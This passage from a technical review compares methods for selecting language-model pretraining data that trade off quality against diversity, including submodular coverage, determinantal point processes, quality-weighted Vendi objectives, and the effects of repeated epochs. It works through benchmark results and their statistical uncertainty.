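where s_ij is the similarity of items i and j. This is much the same as the coverage measure C(S), but with similarities in place of distances, so a higher value is better. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), which concerns training on several responses to each prompt, adds quality by using fractional powers of each candidate's quality score. Multiplying each similarity by the selected item's quality to the power α gives

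F(S) = Σ max q_j^α s_ij.

With α = 0, quality has no effect. The next table applies the rule to the six-document pool with α = 1 and a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 across topics. Each entry is the gain from adding a document.

| Candidate | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on A (score 5) | 15 | already chosen | already chosen |
| Other 5 on A | 15 | 0 | 0 |
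| Best on B (score 3) | 6 | 6 | already chosen |
| Only one on C (score 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first document selected on topic A gains 5 points for each of the three documents on that topic in the pool. A second adds nothing, because the first already represents the topic just as well. The rule therefore selects one document per topic, and no value of α would change that with this all-or-nothing similarity.

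Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose item X covers documents 1 to 4, Y covers 1, 2 and 5, and Z covers 3, 4 and 6. If we can select only two items, the greedy method takes X first, then Y or Z, for a total of five documents. Selecting Y and Z would cover all six.

Greedy selection's shortfall is limited if the function is monotone (adding an item never lowers it), submodular, and 0 for the empty set. Let OPT be the value of the best set of k items. At any step, adding all k of those items would close the gap between the current value and OPT. Because gains shrink as a set grows, at least one of those items must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which is less than OPT/e, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. *Mathematical Programming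 in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the guarantee covers the chosen function, not the accuracy of a model trained on the set.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, use a sharper version of this guarantee that depends on the function's curvature c, the largest share of its initial gain that any item loses once every other item is in the set. The guarantee becomes (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 63% when c = 1 and 79% when c = 0.5. In their experiments on gradients from fine-tuning data, gains fell to half their starting level within 10 to 30 selections. They attribute this to conflicts between gradients and subtract a penalty for items whose gradients oppose the average of those already chosen. But their bound depends on squared products of gradients, which are just as large when two gradients agree as when they oppose each other, so redundancy could explain some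 of the decline.

Computation is the main obstacle at web scale. A billion documents have 10¹⁸ pairwise similarities, and a simple greedy method would recalculate the gains after every choice. Because gains never grow as items are added, a program can keep old gains as upper limits and recalculate only those at the top of the list. It can also consider only a random sample of candidates at each step. *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2025) splits the pool into batches and selects greedily within each. Items in different batches then don't affect one another's gains, so the selected set can contain the same kind of document many times. The paper's function is also only approximately submodular, which weakens the guarantee to 1 − e^(−γ) for some γ of at most 1, or 39% when γ = 0.5.

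A coverage rule also depends on how it measures similarity. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ran one diversity-based method with different embeddings and found that the choice of embedding affected the resulting models' performance. Embeddings from a small version of the model under training ignored word order but did as well as the best general-purpose ones.

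### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over sets in which similar items seldom appear together. Physicists devised it to describe fermions, a class of particles that includes electrons. Kulesza and Taskar showed how to separate quality from similarity in it. Picture each item as an arrow whose direction represents its content, and stretch the arrow in proportion to its quality score. The probability of a set is then proportional to the squared volume of the box that its arrows span. For two items with quality q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, this is

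q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

Two documents that both score 5 and have a similarity of 0.9 give 119. Replacing one of them with a document that scores 3 and has a similarity of 0.1 to the other gives 223, so the second pair is more likely to be selected. Two exact copies give 0 whatever their scores.

To select data, a curator looks for the most probable set. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, write the quantity to maximise as

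λ Σ log qᵢ + (1 − λ) log det(K),

where K is the matrix of similarities among the selected items and λ sets the weight on quality. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so they use greedy selection. Its running time is proportional to the size of the pool times the size of the selected set times the length of the embeddings. Wang and colleagues consider that feasible for several hundred thousand examples, which is enough for fine-tuning but far short of a web crawl.

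Like the log-determinant measure, a DPP with plain dot-product similarity gives a volume of 0 to any set with more items than embedding dimensions. In the six-document pool, where the embeddings of documents on the same topic point in the same direction, every set of four has probability 0. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a similarity that decreases with distance.

Another solution adds 1 to each diagonal entry of a matrix built from the items, which keeps the determinant above 0. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, use functions of this form,

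f(S) = log det(I + Σ v vᵀ), summed over the arrows v of the selected items,

to choose documents for a model that has already had its first round of pretraining. They calculate the function on two reweighted versions of each document's gradient. One emphasises weights that matter for what the model already knows, and the other emphasises weights that are free to change.

This function has diminishing returns. A topic with n arrows in the same direction, each of length q, contributes log(1 + q²n), which levels off faster than in the square-root example. With 100 places, topics of quality 5 and 3, and no overlap between topics, the best split is almost exactly 50 to 50. This is because log(1 + q²n) is close to log q² + log n once n is large, so quality adds a constant that hardly depends on how many items the topic gets. A curator who wants quality to affect the split has to give it extra weight.

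Both of the later methods also scale further. Zhao and colleagues process the pool in a single pass, accepting a document if its gain exceeds a threshold and running several thresholds in parallel. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* measures how much a document with embedding z would expand the volume of the data already selected. The calculation is

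gain = zᵀ G⁻¹ z,

where G summarises the selected data in a matrix with one row per embedding dimension. All candidates in a batch share the same G, so the method processed one crawl dump in about 3 hours, compared with 217 hours for the method of Fan and colleagues. It has no term for quality, however. The gain is largest for documents that point in directions that the selected data have not yet covered, and a page of random characters could easily be one of them.

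### The quality-weighted Vendi objective

Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, proposed multiplying the Vendi score of a set by the mean quality of its items. They explain that scaling each item's vector by its quality, as in a DPP, would not work. The Vendi score depends only on how evenly the eigenvalues are spread, so improving one item can lower it. With this scaling, two unrelated items of quality 1 would have a score of 2, but raising one of them to quality 5 would reduce the score to 1.18.

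Taking logarithms and adding a weight a between 0 and 1 gives a version that a curator can adjust:

a × ln(mean quality) + (1 − a) × ln(Vendi).

The next table applies this to the three kinds of set a curator could choose from the six-document pool. It uses the best documents of each kind and the same all-or-nothing similarity as before.

| Documents chosen | Mean quality | Vendi score | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.95 |
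|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from A | 4.67 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| Two from A, one other | 4.33 | 1.89 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| One from each topic | 3.67 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.29 |

The best set is one document per topic when a is below about 0.73, two documents from A and one other when a is between about 0.73 and 0.90, and all of A when a is higher.

These thresholds depend on how quality and similarity are scored. Multiplying every quality score by 10 changes nothing, because it adds the same constant to each row. Adding 5 to every quality score keeps the ranking and the gaps between documents the same, but it moves the thresholds from 0.73 and 0.90 to 0.86 and 0.95. At a = 0.8, the best set then changes from two documents on A to one per topic. A different similarity function would also move the thresholds. A weight that works for one classifier and one pool is therefore a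 poor guide to the right weight for another.

*Spokes*, which applies this objective to pretraining data, used a weight on quality of 0.001 for one corpus and 0.0005 for another. Quality still influenced the selection at 0.001, where the chosen set shared 69% of its documents with the set chosen for quality alone and 65% with the set chosen for diversity alone. (Two random halves of a pool would share 50%.) The researchers picked the weight by comparing these overlaps, which show the balance between quality and diversity better than the weight itself does.

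Quality scores must also be positive. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the product of mean quality and Vendi score is meaningful only if the mean is not negative, and the logarithm of a negative mean is undefined. Scores centred on zero therefore can't be used unless the curator shifts them first, and the size of the shift changes the balance between quality and diversity.

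Nguyen and Dieng select items greedily but do not prove a guarantee for this method. At web scale, *Spokes* gives every document an adjustable weight, improves all the weights together over fewer than 20 rounds, and keeps the documents with the largest weights. The optimisation took about 8 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, compared with about 16 for semantic deduplication. The 8 hours exclude computing the gradients that the optimisation starts from.

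### Unusual items that are merely broken

Every rule that rewards difference can select broken text, and the averaging in the Vendi objective makes this especially easy. Suppose a curator has 999 documents of equal quality with a Vendi score of 100. The curator can add either another document of the usual kind, which changes almost nothing, or a page of gibberish that has a quality score of 0 and resembles nothing else in the set. The gibberish lowers the logarithm of mean quality by 0.0010 but raises the logarithm of the Vendi score by 0.0033. If a is below about 0.77, adding the gibberish therefore raises the objective more than adding the usual document. A DPP would not select this page, since an arrow of length 0 spans no volume, but it could still select one with a low positive score.

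Other features can make an item look unusual. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that methods seeking varied gradients favoured examples with short responses or very large gradients. When they ran a DPP on gradients without scaling them to equal magnitude, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 34 tokens, compared with 90 after random selection. Its answers beat a reference model's 8% of the time, compared with 18% after random selection.

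A curator can reduce the problem by removing items below a quality floor before applying any diversity rule. But the floor relies on a quality score, so it can remove the rare cases that the diversity rule is meant to protect. Sachdeva and colleagues give the example of a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester, which a perplexity filter would reject, probably because it uses uncommon but valid combinations of words.

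## Does diversity-aware selection improve pretrained language models?

Several research groups have tested rules like these by pretraining one model on each selected set and comparing average accuracy on benchmarks. Models trained on text selected for a balance of quality and diversity usually beat those trained on the highest-scoring text, typically by one to three points. Some of these leads fall within the uncertainty of the averages, and most of the models were small, with between half a billion and three billion parameters. The groups kept very different fractions of their pools, from 1.5% to half.

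### One sampling rule for each topic

Because a quality threshold also changes the mix of topics, *QuaDMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) searched for the topic mix and the threshold together. Its documents came from RefinedWeb, an English web dataset of more than 570 billion tokens. A classifier assigned each document to one of 26 topics, and three scorers rated its quality: the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the DCLM classifier and AskLLM, which uses the probability that a large language model answers "Yes" when asked about the text. The method then determines how often each document appears in the training set.

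1. Merge. Add up the three scores, using weights that differ from topic to topic.
2. Rank. Within the topic, find r, the share of tokens that score at least as well as the document. A document with r = 0.05 is at the edge of its topic's best 5%.
3. Sample. If r is no larger than a cut-off ω, the expected number of copies is

S(r) = (2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − r))))^η + ε.

If r is above the cut-off ω, the expected number of copies is ε. An expected number of 1.3 means one copy and a 30% chance of a second. The setting λ controls how steeply the number falls as quality drops, η scales it, and ε gives every document a small chance of selection. For example, with ω = 0.05, λ = 100, η = 1 and ε = 0, the best document in a topic appears 1.99 times on average, a document at r = 0.04 appears 1.46 times, and a document at the cut-off appears once. Raising ω for one topic selects more documents from that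 topic, including lower-quality ones.

Each topic has three merging weights and four sampling settings, so 26 topics require 182 values. Liu and colleagues used tiny proxy models to search for good values.

1. They drew 3,000 random settings and used each to sample a training set of one billion tokens.
2. They trained a model with one million parameters on each set and measured its loss on a validation set. Each run took about an hour on one H100.
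3. They fitted a regression model to predict the loss from the settings, using 2,800 of the runs, and checked it on the other 200.
4. They predicted the loss for 100,000 new random settings and averaged the ten best.

The search took about 3,000 GPU hours, more than the roughly 2,300 GPU hours (32 GPUs for three days) needed to train one final model with 530 million parameters on 500 billion tokens. The search is therefore economical only if a developer reuses the settings or trains a larger model. The next table gives the final models' average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

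| Selection method | Distinct tokens selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 billion | 32.3 |
| Tuned topic shares, no quality score | 500 billion | 33.6 |
| AskLLM, top-scoring | 30 billion | 35.5 |
| DCLM classifier, top-scoring | 30 billion | 36.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, top-scoring | 30 billion | 37.4 |
| QuaDMix, tuned on OpenHermes | 30 billion | 39.0 |
| QuaDMix, tuned on benchmark training data | 30 billion | 39.5 |

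The last two rows differ in the validation set that guided the search. The first used 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, the collection of instructions and responses that also supplied trusted text for the DCLM classifier. The second used the training questions of five of the nine benchmarks in the final test. The test questions were different, but the search still favoured topics that suit those benchmarks, selecting more text about health and science and less about sports and computers. The fairer estimate is therefore 39.0. In the Olmo 3 project, Ettinger and colleagues guard against this problem by keeping four benchmarks out of development.

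QuaDMix's 6.7-point lead over random selection reflects both the choice of data and how often it was repeated. The random-selection model trained on 500 billion different tokens once, while the QuaDMix model trained on 30 billion tokens nearly 17 times. The FineWeb-Edu model also trained on 30 billion distinct tokens, so QuaDMix's 1.6-point lead over it is a cleaner comparison. A single mathematics benchmark accounts for about 0.5 points of that lead, and scores on it ranged from 2.3% to 12.2% across the paper's experiments.

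Liu and colleagues also repeated the search with one scorer at a time, which helps separate the effect of the topic settings from the effect of combining scorers. With AskLLM alone, the search gave an average score of 35.2, compared with 35.5 from taking AskLLM's top documents. With the DCLM classifier, the averages were 37.3 for the search and 36.7 for the top documents. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, both methods averaged 37.4, and their scores match in every category, so the paper may have reported one run twice. The search average rose to 38.7 with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM together, and to 39.0 with all three scorers. Most of the gain appeared only when the method combined scorers that prefer different pages. However, no run combined the three scorers at 30 billion tokens without the topic settings, so these results can't fully separate the two effects.

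Relaxing the quality cut-offs made the models worse. The average fell from 39.0 to 36.8 with 90 billion distinct tokens, and to 35.1 with 180 billion. The best set used only about the top 5% of the pool, so in this experiment breadth helped only among documents that had already passed a very strict quality cut-off.

### A weight for every document

*Spokes* avoids topics altogether and applies the quality-weighted Vendi objective to individual documents, using the adjustable weights mentioned earlier. Let wᵢ be the weight of document i, where all the weights add up to 1. Let qᵢ be the document's quality score and zᵢ its shortened gradient, scaled to length 1. The mean quality of the weighted collection is Σ wᵢqᵢ. Its Vendi score comes from the eigenvalues λₖ of

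G = Σ wᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ,

a matrix with 1,024 rows.

In each round, the program calculates how much the objective would rise if a document's weight increased slightly. It multiplies the weight by the exponential of that slope times a step size, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. For the diversity part of the objective, differentiating the entropy gives the slope as

Σₖ (uₖ · zᵢ)² log(1/λₖ),

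minus a constant that is the same for every document, where uₖ is the direction that belongs to eigenvalue λₖ. If a document's gradient lies along a direction that already holds 10% of the total weight, the sum is log 10, or 2.3. If that direction holds only 0.1% of the weight, the sum is 6.9, so the document gains weight much faster. After the last round, the method keeps the documents with the largest weights.

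The method also does not reliably remove exact duplicates. Two copies have the same gradient and quality score, so the formula keeps their weights equal if they start equal. The final selection will then tend to keep both or drop both, so a curator still needs ordinary deduplication first.

The researchers tested the method on two pools of 200 billion tokens, one from DCLM, an already heavily filtered web corpus, and the other from FineWeb. Each selection method kept half of a pool, and the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the 100 billion tokens it kept. In batches of DCLM text, the G-Vendi score was 315 for random selection and 520 when the method optimised diversity alone. When it optimised both diversity and quality, the G-Vendi score was 425 and the mean FineWeb-Edu rating was 2.95. Quality filtering gave a G-Vendi score of 315 and a mean rating of 3.18.

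Compared with random selection, selecting for diversity alone raised the average over ten benchmarks by 0.4 points on DCLM and 0.5 on FineWeb. Selecting for both diversity and quality raised the average by 1.5 points on DCLM and 1.4 on FineWeb. The combined method also beat quality filtering by 1.0 points on DCLM and 1.9 on FineWeb.

### How large a gain could come from chance?

A benchmark contains a limited sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

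√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical size of the variation from one sample to another. *Spokes* takes its ten benchmarks from the testing standard in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which uses 14,042 questions for MMLU, 500 for the science benchmark OpenBookQA, and between 1,000 and 1,267 for each of the others. For the model trained on random DCLM text, this gives a standard error of 0.4 points on MMLU, 2.2 on OpenBookQA and about 1.5 on most of the rest. Squaring these ten errors, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by ten gives a standard error of 0.47 points for the average.

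The error of a difference between two models depends on how often they get the same questions right. If ρ is the correlation between their right and wrong answers, and their averages have similar errors, the standard error of the difference is about

0.47 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

Models trained on similar data will agree on many questions, but the paper does not report their individual answers, so the next table gives the standard error for three possible values of ρ. By a common rule of thumb, a gap smaller than twice its standard error could easily be chance.

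| Correlation between the models' answers | Standard error of the difference | Twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The gains from diversity alone, 0.4 and 0.5 points, are too small to distinguish from chance in any of these cases, while the combined method's gains of 1.5 and 1.4 points are large enough in all of them. The combined method's 1.0-point lead over quality filtering on DCLM can be distinguished from chance only if the models' answers are fairly strongly correlated.

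Gu and colleagues cap five of the ten benchmarks at 1,000 questions, partly because they think that choices such as prompt format cause more variation. Using every available question would lower the error of the average only from 0.47 to 0.39, since OpenBookQA has just 500 questions. The estimate also leaves out variation in training. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights will score differently, but *Spokes* gives only one score per method and no measure of this spread.

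Estimates of sampling error also assume that each question tests much the same ability, which may not be true of BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On FineWeb, the model trained on quality-filtered text scored 49.5% on BoolQ, compared with 64.1% for the model trained on random text. The gap between these two models was much smaller on each of the other nine benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues removed BoolQ from their test suite because models usually swung between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the other one. A large change in a BoolQ score may therefore reflect a change in a model's default answer more than a change in what it understands. The next table gives the averages without BoolQ.

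| Selection method | DCLM, ten benchmarks | DCLM, without BoolQ | FineWeb, ten benchmarks | FineWeb, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Semantic deduplication | 52.5 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| Quality filtering | 53.0 | 51.8 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Diversity alone | 52.9 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 44.3 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 52.7 | 46.5 | 44.6 |

Without BoolQ, the combined method's lead over quality filtering on FineWeb falls from 1.9 points to about 0.6, which is roughly one standard error. Diversity alone goes from about 0.6 points better than random selection to 1.4, and quality filtering goes from slightly worse than random to 1.1 points better. All three methods then beat random selection but are hard to tell apart. On DCLM, quality and diversity tie exactly, and combining them adds 0.9 points.

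MMLU gives the most precise single comparison because it has so many questions. On FineWeb, selecting for diversity alone raised the MMLU score from 27.8% to 29.4%, a gain of about three standard errors even if the models' answers were uncorrelated. On DCLM the score rose only 0.3 points, perhaps because that pool had already been heavily curated.

The quality filter in these tests was also mild. Because each method had to keep half the pool, the filter's threshold on FineWeb was only 1.07 on the FineWeb-Edu scale, whereas the usual threshold of 3 keeps less than a tenth of the text. Beating such a loose filter is weak evidence of how the method would do against a strict one.

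### Diverse web text and computer code

Fan and colleagues used their greedy method to choose 1.5% of the 590 million files in SlimPajama, a large English corpus. They trained models with repeated passes over this text, for 50 billion tokens in all. A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 45.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for a random 1.5% and 44.8 for the best competing method, which spreads its picks across several kinds of quality rating. Without BoolQ, one of the seven benchmarks, those leads fall from 2.3 and 0.4 points to 1.8 and 0.1.

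*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* tests a diversity method against a strong quality filter. The researchers took one release of Common Crawl and applied basic rules and deduplication but no quality filtering, so that the pool kept its original variety. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. When they kept half the pool, the model trained on text chosen by leverage score averaged 48.2 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 47.7 for random selection. When they kept 40%, it averaged 48.9. By the same kind of calculation as before, these averages have a standard error of about 0.56, so the first gain could be chance and the second is less likely to be. The paper's headline improvement of 1.31 points is over its weakest baseline, which resamples the web to resemble Wikipedia and books.

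The DCLM classifier did better than either, averaging 50.2 when it kept 40% of the pool, but its advantage did not extend to code. The researchers measured code performance by how many bits per byte the model needed to predict correct programs, where lower is better. They then repeated the comparison with training sets that were 70% web text and 30% source code selected by leverage score from the StarCoderData collection.

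| Web text | General accuracy, web only | Bits per byte on code, web only | General accuracy, with code added | Bits per byte on code, with code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 | 49.3 | 0.645 |
| Top 40% by leverage score | 48.9 | 2.56 | 49.9 | 0.625 |
| Top 40% by DCLM classifier | 50.2 | 2.67 | 51.5 | 0.637 |

When trained only on web text, the classifier's model was worse at code than the model trained on diverse text, though better than the random one. The researchers attribute this weakness to the classifier keeping too little code-related text, as its trusted examples are mostly questions, answers and explanations. Adding source code shrank the gap with the diverse model from 0.10 bits per byte to 0.012 and gave the classifier's model the highest general accuracy in the comparison.

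Most of that improvement came from having code in the training set at all. With randomly chosen code, the model trained on classifier-filtered web text needed 0.663 bits per byte, and choosing the code by leverage score lowered this to 0.637. The researchers also tried applying the diversity method to only the code or only the web text. Strictly filtered web text with diverse code gave 0.637 bits per byte and 51.5% general accuracy, compared with 0.660 and 50.5% for diverse web text with unselected code. The diversity method was therefore more useful on code for a curator with a good quality filter for prose but none for code. This fits the researchers' argument that diversity helps most where quality is hard to define.

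### Separating quality scores that rise together

A curator can also look for variety within quality itself. *Learning from the Best, Differently* begins with an experiment on selecting only the highest-scoring text. The researchers scored text from Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus from Nvidia, and built sets ranging from the top 100 billion tokens to the top 900 billion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each set. The highest-scoring set produced the worst model, and its documents were closer together in embedding space than those in the larger sets. Drawing from a wider range of scores improved the results.

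The researchers blame correlated scores. They had a large language model rate documents from 0 to 5 on 11 criteria, including coherence, depth of knowledge, difficulty and factual accuracy. Almost all the criteria were at least slightly correlated, so adding them up counts some properties several times. Their method, ODiS, uses principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measurements with uncorrelated combinations of them. If depth and difficulty usually rise together and vary by similar amounts, the first principal component is roughly their sum and the second roughly their difference. Ranking by the sum finds documents that are both deep and difficult. Ranking by the difference finds documents that are deep but easy to follow, which the first ranking would miss.

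ODiS keeps the first four components and trains a small model to predict each one from the text. It then fills a quarter of the budget with the top-scoring documents on each component. The four selections overlapped by only about 2%. The next table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks as the researchers added components while keeping the total at 100 billion tokens.

| Components used | Average accuracy |
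|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 66.5 |

Random selection from the same pool scored 63.2, about six points higher than ranking on the first component alone. Averaging the four components into one score and taking the top documents gave 60.0, also worse than random. The gain came from splitting the budget among the components, though some of it could come from including more kinds of text. Neither end of a component is inherently better, because the analysis determines its direction only up to a reversal. The "top" of the second component might therefore favour deep, easy documents or shallow, difficult ones.

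The averages of 60.0 and 63.2 are means of the five listed scores, because the paper's printed averages do not match those scores in three rows, including the one for averaged components. The paper also reports the four-component method in two tables, with averages of 66.3 and 65.6 for what looks like the same setup. That 0.7-point difference roughly indicates how much repeated results vary. Scores on the social reasoning benchmark are near 85%, while models in the *Spokes* experiments scored about 45% on a benchmark of the same name. The two studies may have used different scoring methods, so this paper's averages are not comparable with those from other studies.

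*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that selecting by quality alone gave sharply diminishing returns during long training runs, and that selecting by diversity alone discarded too many good documents. Its method resembles the document weights above. It gives each document a probability of entering the training set and adjusts these probabilities to raise a score that combines quality and diversity.

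### How released corpora set the balance

Teams that release a corpus settle the balance on behalf of everyone who later trains on it. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan built CuraWeb, an English corpus of two trillion tokens, from 12 years of Common Crawl. *CuraWeb* describes a final sampling stage that gives each document a score

s = 0.6q + 0.4d,

where q measures the value of its content and d its diversity. The content measure adds up ratings for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning. For diversity, the researchers grouped 6.4 billion documents into about 49,000 clusters by embedding, and gave higher scores to documents in loose clusters far from the others. They then sampled documents with a probability that rises steeply with s.

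To compare corpora, the researchers trained models with three billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks, along with two properties of each corpus. The effective number of topics is converted, as described earlier, from the topic entropy they measured over 26 broad subjects. The content score is their own combined rating.

| Corpus | Effective number of topics | Content score | Average accuracy |
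|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 0.610 | 44.3 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 0.457 | 45.3 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 0.521 | 48.1 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 0.448 | 46.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 0.392 | 45.7 |

Of the five corpora, FineWeb-Edu has the highest content score, the narrowest range of topics and the lowest accuracy. This would be expected if selecting too strongly for quality lowers accuracy, but comparing five corpora that differ in many ways cannot establish the cause. CuraWeb's 1.8-point lead over DCLM cannot come from a wider spread of topics, because DCLM's spread is slightly wider. About nine-tenths of that lead comes from three benchmarks of school mathematics and academic knowledge. CuraWeb was 2.6 points behind DCLM on a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns.

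The lead may come more from what CuraWeb kept before sampling. Its creators relaxed several standard cleaning rules, such as one that removes pages with many symbols, and exempted documents on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. This kept 87.3% of documents at that stage, compared with 32.6% under the usual rules. Replacing the sampling stage with uniform random sampling lowered performance. But the creators did not compare the weight of 0.6 with a weight of 1, which would have removed the diversity term, so the test does not show how much diversity contributed.

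Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3 Mix to pretrain Olmo 3 and set the balance largely through its mixture of sources. The next table compares the cleaned pool with the final mixture.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mixture | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
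| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The mixture has about half as many tokens of web text as the pool, but three times as many tokens of code and more than four times as many from mathematical web pages. The pool has too little code and math to supply these amounts, so the model sees many of those documents several times. Ettinger and colleagues made decisions about the web text using models of up to one billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens, much like those in the experiments above. They found that models this small score no better than chance on many harder benchmarks, so they measured how well the models predicted the correct answers, in bits per byte, instead of counting right answers.

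Two later studies examine how to choose such mixtures. *Olmix* (2026) uses the same kind of test, training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from 24 web topics and comparing design choices by bits per byte on 52 tasks. *LinMix* (2026) trains proxy models with 30 and 60 million parameters on different mixtures of 24 topics, or of 288 combinations of topic and format, and estimates how much each domain contributes. In the simplest version of its method, the best mixture fills the budget from the domains with the highest estimates first, taking as much from each as its cap allows. Without caps, the whole budget would go to one domain, so the caps prevent the concentration that diminishing returns prevented in the square-root example. The breadth of the mixture therefore depends heavily on where the curator sets them.

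Later users often adopt these decisions as they are. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of a different type of language model, used the source weights of Dolma 3 Mix unchanged, but kept repeated passages marked for removal in the corpus. These passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of the text.

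## Does the best balance depend on how much compute is available?

A filter that suits a small training run can leave too little text for a large one. The developer then has to repeat the filtered text, and each repetition teaches the model less than the one before. Eventually, new text of lower quality becomes more useful than another pass over the best text. Researchers broadly agree on this mechanism, but their experimental estimates of when that point arrives differ widely.

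### How a strict filter leads to repetition

Researchers usually estimate the compute for a training run as C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus from *DataComp-LM*, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so the run would take more than five epochs, or full passes over the text. With FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens, it would take about 15.

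To find out what repeated text is worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. One of the largest trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion. The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect as E epochs over U distinct tokens:

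D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/15)).

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.59 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |

Under this formula, no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original text. The formula still overstates the value of heavy repetition because it has no term for overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. The researchers note that the formula overestimates the performance of models whose loss rose partway through training, such as those trained for 44 epochs.

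*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) linked the choice of filter to how often training repeats the same data, using models that learn to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a filter modelled on the one behind LAION, a widely used image dataset, kept the tenth whose images and captions matched best. When models trained on 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, when models had trained on each filtered pair around 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

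They also sorted the pool into tenths by quality and measured how quickly each became less useful with repeated passes. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the third-best tenth on its first pass. According to their fitted curves for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the top tenth was best for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top fifth for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These thresholds may not carry over to text. Image-caption training compares each image with many captions, so a pool of n pairs offers about n² comparisons, and a larger pool might stay useful for more passes.

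### What another epoch costs

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition without relying on a fitted formula for effective data. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was close to

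0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (E − 1)N/U.

Repeating training text becomes less useful as the number of extra epochs rises, but this loss is smaller when there are more distinct tokens per parameter. A second epoch was 87% to 102% as useful as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

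The formula shows why strict filters work less well at high compute. When E is large, E − 1 is close to E, and since D = EU, z is about ND/U², which equals C/(6U²). At the same compute, a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool makes z about 100 times larger than training on the whole pool does, as long as both sets repeat many times. The filter's benefit has to outweigh a penalty that grows with compute.

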